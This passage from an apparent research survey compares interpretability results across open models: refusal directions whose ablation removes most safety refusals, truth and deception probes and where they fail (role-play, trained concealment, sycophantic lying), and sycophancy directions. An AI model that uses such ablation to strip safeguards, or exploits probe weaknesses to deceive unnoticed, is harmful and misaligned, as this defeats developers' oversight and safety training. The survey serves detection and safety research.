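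Directions will look alike when a model is steered so strongly that it refuses almost everything. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues still found that the directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The directions differed most in the wording they produced. For example, the direction for humanising questions produced reminders that the model is not a person, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. This pattern may arise because the categories share a core of refusal features and add others specific to a topic or style, as SAEs for Gemma and Llama suggested.

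The differences were much larger with ablation, both between directions and between models. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused. WildGuardMix and CoCoNot are public collections of prompts.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals, WildGuardMix | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Safety refusals, CoCoNot | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
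| Refusals of harmless prompts | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| All eleven categories mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories worked well in every model, unlike directions from single categories. The two safety directions gave very different results within Qwen-7B, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. The low figures for the WildGuardMix direction are hard to reconcile with another finding by Joad and colleagues that ablating this direction nearly eliminates refusals of safety-related prompts.

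Comparisons between categories are weakened by differences in the prompts' topic and phrasing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set includes a request for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and a request for something it should not provide, such as a real person's private number. Each of these prompts has a control with almost the same wording that the model should answer.

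Son and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. If shared wording explained the similarity between the two kinds of refusal, the controls should be no more alike than the refusals. The controls were more alike at every layer of all six models, so something set the refusals apart. The team then subtracted each control from its refusal prompt and averaged the results to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

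The team also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common axis, but this adds no evidence beyond the cosine between the two directions. The axis bisects them, so for unit-length directions with cosine c, the projection is always √((1 + c)/2). Even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71.

Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80.5% to 86.3% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58.0% to 63.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This asymmetry appeared in all six models, making it one of the better-replicated findings about the structure of refusal. However, the six models come from only three families, and the team kept only prompts on which all six behaved as intended, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

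### Where models differ

Steering a model along a direction only weakly related to the refusal direction can also change whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a compliant-persona direction from system prompts that asked for compliant or non-compliant behaviour. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so steering along it is not equivalent to subtracting the refusal direction.

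On 313 harmful prompts, persona steering reduced refusal from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama but only from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Of the steered Llama replies, 42.2% complied and 56.2% were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful content, so counting every non-refusal as compliance would have exaggerated the effect.

To test whether the persona direction was responsible, Zhong and Li removed it at various layers after adding it. Removal at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but they had added the direction at that same layer, so this largely undid the steering. Removal at layer 22 is a more informative test. It restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, while removing a random direction there left refusal at 1.6% and 32.3%. Both models therefore have a stage at which persona affects refusal, though the size of the effect differs greatly.

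The effect of ablation also varies in size. In an informal replication on seven small models, an independent researcher ablated the best single direction and had another language model score compliance. The scores were about 96% for Qwen3-1.7B, 90% for Qwen-1.8B and Gemma-2B, and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 39% for Phi-3-mini, 21% for Llama-3.2-1B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating four directions together raised the score for Llama-3.2-1B to 36%.

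This suggests that refusal in Llama-3.2-1B is spread over several directions, although most of it remained after the researcher removed four. The researcher may also have missed a better direction by reading activations only at the final token. Arditi and colleagues searched all the template tokens and chose an earlier one for both Llama-3 models. But the final token worked in Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of token may not be the whole explanation.

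Most of these models were not trained to reason at length before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, disrupts simple steering of refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so findings from ordinary chat models may not hold for reasoning models.

### Refusal across languages

Tests across languages are in one respect easier to interpret than tests across models, because the weights and activation coordinates stay the same. A refusal direction extracted from English prompts can be applied to German ones without mapping it into another activation space. These tests show whether one model handles refusal similarly in different languages, but not whether models trained on different data handle it similarly to one another.

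In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Ablating the refusal direction extracted from English prompts increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. In three models from different families, ablating directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance across languages, usually to close to or above 90%. Within a model, the directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

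Without any intervention, the same three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 10% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik before any intervention. When compliance starts this high, ablation has little room to raise it, so Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room it used:

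Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For example, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977. The increase is only about 10 points, but it is 81% of the largest possible increase (Δ = 0.098/0.121 = 0.81). The English direction thus worked well in all three languages, and the Belarusian direction worked well in English and Tajik.

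The Bashkir and Tajik directions did much worse. Ablating the Bashkir direction hardly changed compliance in English and lowered it in Bashkir. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (Δ = 0.30). Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any of the languages is therefore too strong for Tajik.

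The results are probably weaker because the method relies on the model refusing harmful prompts. If a model accepts nearly all the harmful prompts in a language, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts contains little information about refusal. The choice of layer may also matter. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, which Ivanova used for extraction, but matched it best around layers 35 to 40. These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages tested.

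### Which version of the claim replicates

The claim that some direction controls refusal has replicated in most of the chat models tested, including models from several developers and with different safety training. The clearest exceptions are the small Llama-3.2 models and Phi-3-mini, though the evidence for these exceptions is informal.

There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that refusal has the same structure in every model. Even among the original thirteen models, the best direction was at different layers and token positions. The layer ranged from 26% of the way through Llama-2 70B to 78% of the way through Qwen 72B, and the token was the last one in nine models, the second-to-last in one and the fifth-to-last in three. On Trott's axes, the finding replicated functionally but not positionally.

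Some structural patterns recur, such as the separation of harmfulness from refusal and the asymmetry between safety and knowledge refusals. However, most of this evidence comes from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and results from models that share a developer or training data are not fully independent. The number of usable dimensions, the effect of ablating a category's direction and the influence of persona vary considerably between models.

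These studies also apply the method separately to each model, so they don't test transfer between models or prompt-level agreement, which Chang and colleagues measured across pretraining runs.

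## Truthfulness and deception probes in released models

Unlike a refusal, a lie often can't be identified from the reply alone, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another, depending on what each model has learned. Studies of truthfulness and deception also train their probes to detect different things, which makes their results harder to compare than those on refusal.

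### What a probe may be reading

A probe described as a lie detector may track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model is trying to mislead someone. These properties often coincide, but each can occur without the others.

| Reply | True? | Believed by the model? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date learned from faulty training data | No | Yes | No |
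| A false line spoken by a character in a story the user requested | No | No | No |
| A sales pitch that hides a fault by mentioning only real strengths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false claim not to know something, meant to conceal it | No | No | Yes |

Many training sets contrast replies like the last one with ordinary honest answers. The two differ in all three columns, so a probe can do well by tracking any one of those columns.

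Belief is the hardest of the three to establish. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, treat a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied, so a probe may fail on such a model because there was no lie to detect.

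### The first truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported that true and false statements separate along a linear direction, and that probes trained on one topic worked on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes' results with those of a classifier given only the wording of each statement. When trained on number comparisons, this classifier judged Spanish–English translations with 49% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the probes reached 97% in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

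The two models differed on a harder test, in which probes trained only on "larger than" sentences had to classify "smaller than" sentences. A classifier that used only the wording got every sentence wrong, because a pair of numbers that makes a "larger than" sentence true makes the matching "smaller than" sentence false. The smaller model's probe was right only 7% of the time, so it had probably learned the order of the numbers rather than truth. The larger model's probe was right 55% of the time.

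Negation can cause a similar reversal. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained it with two directions: a general truth direction g and a direction h whose meaning flips when a sentence contains "not". In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

x = μ + τg + τph

where μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. On affirmative statements alone, the difference of means points along g + h. The score that this probe gives a negated statement, measured from the average, is

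(g + h)·(τg − τh) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖h‖²)

If g is longer than h, the probe also works on negated statements. If h is longer, the probe ranks every false negated statement above every true one.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both cases at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and g about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes transferred well. Two teams probing the same model at different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about negation.

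Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the statements, using two Llama and two Gemma 2 models. Probes trained on single facts worked on negations and conjunctions, but not on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. On lists of five cities in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57 and a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained a truth signal that the first probe did not detect.

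This limit appeared in all four models, but a second finding only partly replicated. Some probes transferred better to simple facts when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. In the Llama models these were mainly the probes trained on arithmetic, while in the Gemma models they were mainly those trained on counting.

### Is there a general truth direction?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was correct. This is a fourth target, distinct from deception because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. They used seven sets of questions on subjects including general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

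In Qwen2.5-7B, most probes did much worse outside the dataset they were trained on. Two general-knowledge probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other, but most pairs were below 0.5 and transferred poorly. A probe trained on six datasets together still did much worse on the seventh than that dataset's own probe. The team reports similar results for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so the failure recurred in three model families.

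"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because with 3,584-dimensional activations, even a cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations from the zero expected by chance.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the others. For example, a probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

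The same probes failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer for the user's. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the dataset labels the true ones as lies.

A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying and tested on the five truth types scored about 0.28, well below chance, because its training labels were inverted. A probe that learned literal truth perfectly from those labels would have its sign backwards and score 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe partly learned literal truth, and reversing its sign would give about 0.72. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of successes and failures, but this extends the result only to a smaller model from the same family.

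Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine does worse because it ignores the fact that activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second axis barely affects either probe's score. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so we would expect a probe to transfer well when its scores closely follow those of a probe trained on the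 test dataset.

The two studies are more compatible than they appear from their titles. Suppose the gap between true and false statements is (1, 2, 0) in geography and (1, 0, 2) in arithmetic, where the first number is a shared truth signal and the others are each specific to one subject. The cosine between these gaps is only 0.2. A geography probe built from (1, 2, 0) separates true from false by 5 units in geography but by only 1 in arithmetic, and irrelevant variation along the second axis could obscure that smaller difference. The direction (1, 0, 0) still separates true from false in both subjects. Two probes can therefore have a low cosine and transfer poorly even when there is a general truth direction that neither has isolated.

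In both studies, a probe trained on several datasets together did about as well, or nearly as well, on each of them as a specialised probe. The studies differ on data left out of training, where the joint probes of Azizian and colleagues did much worse, but the joint probe in Llama-3.3-70B also did well on three earlier deception benchmarks, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying.

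It is unclear whether a joint probe detects one shared signal or adds up several specific ones. Azizian and colleagues found that summing the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as joint training, which favours the second explanation. A steering experiment by Ying and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B also favours it. Most of their domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

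### Post-training and sycophantic lying

Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies by asking models science and mathematics questions, then repeating each question with an invented biography of an expert user who had already chosen an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Llama-3.3-70B did this 8.5% of the time.

They then compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70B and 8B base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The team concludes that post-training moves sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods in activation space, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

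In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the difference between base and chat models appeared only when the team penalised large probe weights more heavily. The finding therefore extends to a second model family, but only with this heavier penalty. Even in the base models, a score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

### Probes for deception

Researchers train many deception probes on instruction pairs. They place the same statement in the model's reply after a system prompt that asks for honesty and after one that asks for deception, then train a probe to tell the two cases apart, so the label coincides exactly with the instruction. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure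 to 73.2%.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, training facts, layer and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer only 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. The prompts therefore mattered much more than the layer in both model families, but the team did not report whether the same prompts worked best in both.

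The study's other results come from Gemma-2-9B alone. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best prompts separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. Some of this gain is luck, because the team chose and scored the prompts on the same data. Luck does not explain all of it, because the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Different kinds of deception seem to need different probes in Gemma-2-9B, but the study does not establish this for other models.

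Deployed models may also deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B either an instruction to deceive or a scenario with an incentive to deceive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, while about 0.01 would be expected by chance.

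Probes transferred unevenly between spontaneous and instructed deception. Those trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed deception. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of deceptive and honest replies classified correctly.) Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained to tell fabrication from omission did much worse, and those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

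For steering, by contrast, the direction from instructed deception had the larger effect. On prompts with an incentive but no instruction, it raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous deception raised it to 46. Luikham notes that the two datasets were labelled differently, which may explain part of the difference between the probes. All of these results come from one model, so there is no evidence yet on whether the asymmetry recurs in others.

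Cooney and colleagues trained separate detectors for each of 31 open models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They tested the detectors on trivia answers that the models gave when prompted to lie or be honest. An instruction-pair probe, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" and two detectors that don't use activations all tended to work better in more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and performance of 0.41 to 0.71.

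The team then trained 13 versions of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide something. Some assume that the user is a woman and use feminine endings when translating into French, but deny knowing the user's gender. Their written reasoning shows the hidden belief, so the denials are more likely to be lies.

On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still usually scored lies higher than honest answers, so part of the failure came from the threshold. The balanced accuracy of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Probes therefore detect prompted lies across many models, but this does not guarantee that they will detect trained lies. The evidence for the failure on trained lies comes from a much narrower set of models, since the two Qwen models are closely related.

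### The role-play stress test

A model that plays a flat-earther will make claims that it would reject as an assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes classify such claims as false, or as true in line with the character's beliefs. They collected 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which answered factual questions both as an assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs.

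They evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. When each reply followed its original prompt, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But the prompt alone was enough to tell which replies were false. They therefore placed both the true and the false reply after the character's prompt, and the AUROCs below come from that setup.

| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
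|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.626 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| Honesty instructions, first method | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 |
| Honesty instructions, second method | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
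| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.916 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Every model has some probes that fail badly, but they are mostly different probes in each model. When we rank the nine probes within each model, the rank correlation is 0.52 between Llama and Gemma 3, 0.32 between the two Gemma models and 0.10 between Llama and Gemma 4. With only nine probes, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt ranks first in all three models.

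One proposed cause of the failures also varies by model. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that some probes detect whether a reply obeys instructions. They tested this with sums in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. In Llama, eight of the nine rows scored below 0.4, as expected if the probes detect obedience rather than truth. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 on this test but only 0.171 on the role-play test, so its low role-play score must have a different cause.

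The team also built a new probe by adding training examples in which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. Its average score was at least 0.900 in each of the three models. In every model, it scored lowest on a fictional character, such as a wizard from Harry Potter or a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. This pattern of errors recurs across two model families, although the same team designed both the probe and the tests.

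### Lies about what a model knows

Al Zami and colleagues ran the same set of tests on models from four developers. They used Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. In some of these replies, a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question. That is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so the wording alone is not enough to tell whether the reply is honest.

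The team compared a persona direction with a knowledge direction. The persona direction is the average activation during deceptive role-play minus the average during honest role-play. The knowledge direction contrasts two sets of questions, those the model can answer and those nobody can, with each question followed by the same scripted denial.

They also scored 1,000 random directions on each dataset. On all the Llama replies about hazardous questions, the central 95% of random directions had AUROCs as high as 0.926, so a meaningless direction could look excellent when compared with 0.5. The table's first row gives the persona direction's lead in average AUROC over probes trained on a single dataset. The other rows give the knowledge direction's AUROC, with the upper limit for random directions in brackets.

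| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction, lead over ordinary probes | +0.184 | −0.106 | +0.094 | +0.175 |
| Knowledge direction, same or similarly worded denials | 0.793 (0.733) | 0.602 (0.584) | 0.840 (0.755) | 0.585 (0.622) |
| Knowledge direction, model trained to hide the user's gender | 0.861 (0.824) | not available | 0.440 (0.765) | not available |

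The persona direction's advantage over ordinary probes recurred in three of the four families. The exception was Qwen, which had stayed in role much less often than the others. The team rewrote the prompts and raised Qwen's share of fully in-role replies from 28% to 69%, but the persona direction still did worse than ordinary probes, so Qwen's failure to stay in role did not fully explain the result.

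The knowledge direction passed the wording-controlled test clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen. Gemma had only 34 suitable lies, too few to tell whether the direction passed. In the models trained to hide the user's gender, the direction passed narrowly in Llama and failed in Mistral. If only Llama had been studied, all three results would have looked like successes.

### From failure across tasks to replication across models

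A probe that fails on new tasks in its own model can still replicate in another model, meaning that the same training method produces a probe that works on the original task. This result is only weak evidence of how the new probe will perform on other tasks.

The formula for negated statements shows why. Suppose g and h are at right angles, with g of length 3 and h of length 2 in model A, and the lengths swapped in model B. In both models, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives true ones a score of +13 and false ones −13, so its AUROC is 1. True negated statements score +5 in model A and −5 in model B, and false ones get the opposite scores, so the AUROC is 1 in model A and 0 in model B. A replication that used only affirmative statements would miss this difference.

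The probe for "Are you a helpful AI?" may be a real example of this, since its AUROC was 0.116 in one Gemma model and 0.916 in the next. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen also works in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, but this does not avoid the problem, because a transferred probe may still respond to the same unwanted correlates.

Researchers should therefore expect a narrow probe to replicate only on the kind of task they built it for. To support any wider claim, they need to run the same set of other tasks in both models and compare the failures as well as the successes. By that standard, the difficulty limit for truth directions has replicated in small Llama and Gemma models, but the ranking of deception probes under role-play has not replicated even between two generations of Gemma.

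## Sycophancy representations in released models

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, so they have to check that two studies measured the same one before asking whether a sycophancy direction replicates.

### Forms of sycophancy

Researchers mostly measure three forms of sycophancy. In the first, the user asks a question and adds a false claim about the answer, and the model agrees even though it answers correctly without the claim. In the second, called capitulation, the model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In the third, the model flatters the user, whether or not the user is right. Some studies also measure agreement with the user's opinions on questions that have no correct answer.

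The first two forms seem to have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour at 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but capitulation was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one. Two assistants could therefore show similar deference because of pretraining but differ in capitulation because of post-training.

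### Three directions in Qwen3-30B

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreement and praise have separate directions in the chat model Qwen3-30B. Their nine datasets cover arithmetic and simple facts. If the question is 18 − 12, for example, agreeing with a user who claims 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who claims 6 is genuine agreement. The team varied praise separately by adding phrases such as "You are brilliant" to some replies. They presented the user as a mathematics professor so that praise for simple arithmetic would clearly be excessive.

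They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly. When the prompt contained no claim from the user, the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next most likely answer and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

For each behaviour, they took the mean activation at the end of replies showing that behaviour and subtracted the mean for all other replies. They did this on each of nine datasets, then found the axis that best fitted the nine resulting directions. The axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 between layers 2 and 10. This fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately from layer 30. The praise axis had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

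The team steered the model to test whether it uses these directions separately. The table gives the change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, averaged across layers. The figure in brackets is the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
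| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects were selective in all three models, but they varied widely in size and were smaller on harder questions. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time, and steering shifted this rate only to between 45.3% and 52.7%. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points.

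The team also removed all nine directions for one behaviour and tried to detect each behaviour in what remained. In later layers, only that behaviour became undetectable. In early layers, removing the directions for one kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect.

### Comparing geometry without a map

Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the geometry and removal tests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. In all four, the two kinds of agreement start out aligned, then separate in the middle layers, while praise stays apart from both throughout. Of these four models, the researchers steered only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, so the causal result covers three of the five models, including the original.

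For this comparison, researchers can compute a table of cosines in each model and compare the tables without a map between the models. This works because each cosine is between two directions in the same model, and rotating the space leaves it unchanged. In the toy model, the directions (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. After the quarter turn they become (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the cosine is still 0.6.

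However, matching tables are weaker evidence than a successful transfer. Unrelated directions usually have a cosine near zero, so praise could easily appear separate from agreement in each model even if the models represented praise quite differently. The change from 0.99 to 0.07 is more distinctive.

Even this change may not require a dedicated representation of sycophancy. Suppose the activation at the end of a reply is

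x = μ + aA + tT

where a is +1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and t is +1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. If the four combinations are equally common, the difference of means for sycophantic agreement points along A − T and the one for genuine agreement along A + T. If A and T are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is

(‖A‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖T‖²)

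T is 7% as long as A when the cosine is 0.99, and 93% as long when the cosine is 0.07. A truth signal that grows in the middle layers, as it does in the studies of truth directions, would therefore produce the observed pattern.

It could also explain the selective steering. Adding A − T pushes the model towards agreement and falsehood. The two effects reinforce each other when the user is wrong and oppose each other when the user is right. The five-model result is good evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable, but the models may share only a general agreement signal and a truth signal.

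### Factual and opinion sycophancy

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that the directions for giving in to the user on facts and on opinions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) but nearly orthogonal in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine −0.11). In each conversation, the user makes a claim, the assistant disagrees or stays neutral, and the user objects. The model under study then writes the next reply.

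| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on factual cases: factual probe / opinion probe | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| AUROC on opinion cases: opinion probe / factual probe | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Steering factual cases: factual direction / opinion direction | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Steering opinion cases: opinion direction / factual direction | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

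The probe and steering results agree with the cosines, so the difference between these two models is probably not an artefact of one method. It may still come from how the models word their replies. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual cases and 0.91 on its opinion cases, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. If Gemma gives in with the same stock apology in both settings, that could make directions read at the end of the conversation align. Each cosine also comes from a single layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that cosines can change greatly with depth.

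An earlier study, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), computed directions for six human personality traits in small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and reported that sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion. The results are preliminary and include no steering experiments, so they add little evidence on whether the geometry replicates.

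### Capitulation and attention heads

Most of the studies so far examine the activation that a whole layer passes on. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared whole-layer activations with the separate outputs of attention heads and of feed-forward blocks, which process each token on its own.

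Probes worked in all three places. In Gemma, a probe on the layer activation reached 99.6% accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions worked much less consistently. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the user objected.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
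| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Layer activation | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In both the Llama and Gemma families, steering worked best on attention heads, and the most informative heads were in the middle layers. The benefit was much larger in Llama, although steering along a random direction produced about a third of it. A researcher who steered only the layer activation might have concluded that Gemma has no usable sycophancy direction.

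Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no usable linear direction for capitulation in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. They read the layer activation just before the model's second answer. In a pilot with 52 Qwen conversations, a difference of means had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With 1,536 numbers per activation and so few examples, the method can separate almost any labelling of its own data. In the full experiment, the best AUROC on held-out questions was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, where shuffled labels did about as well. The same procedure had an AUROC of 1 for detecting whether the user had objected, so it could find a strong signal.

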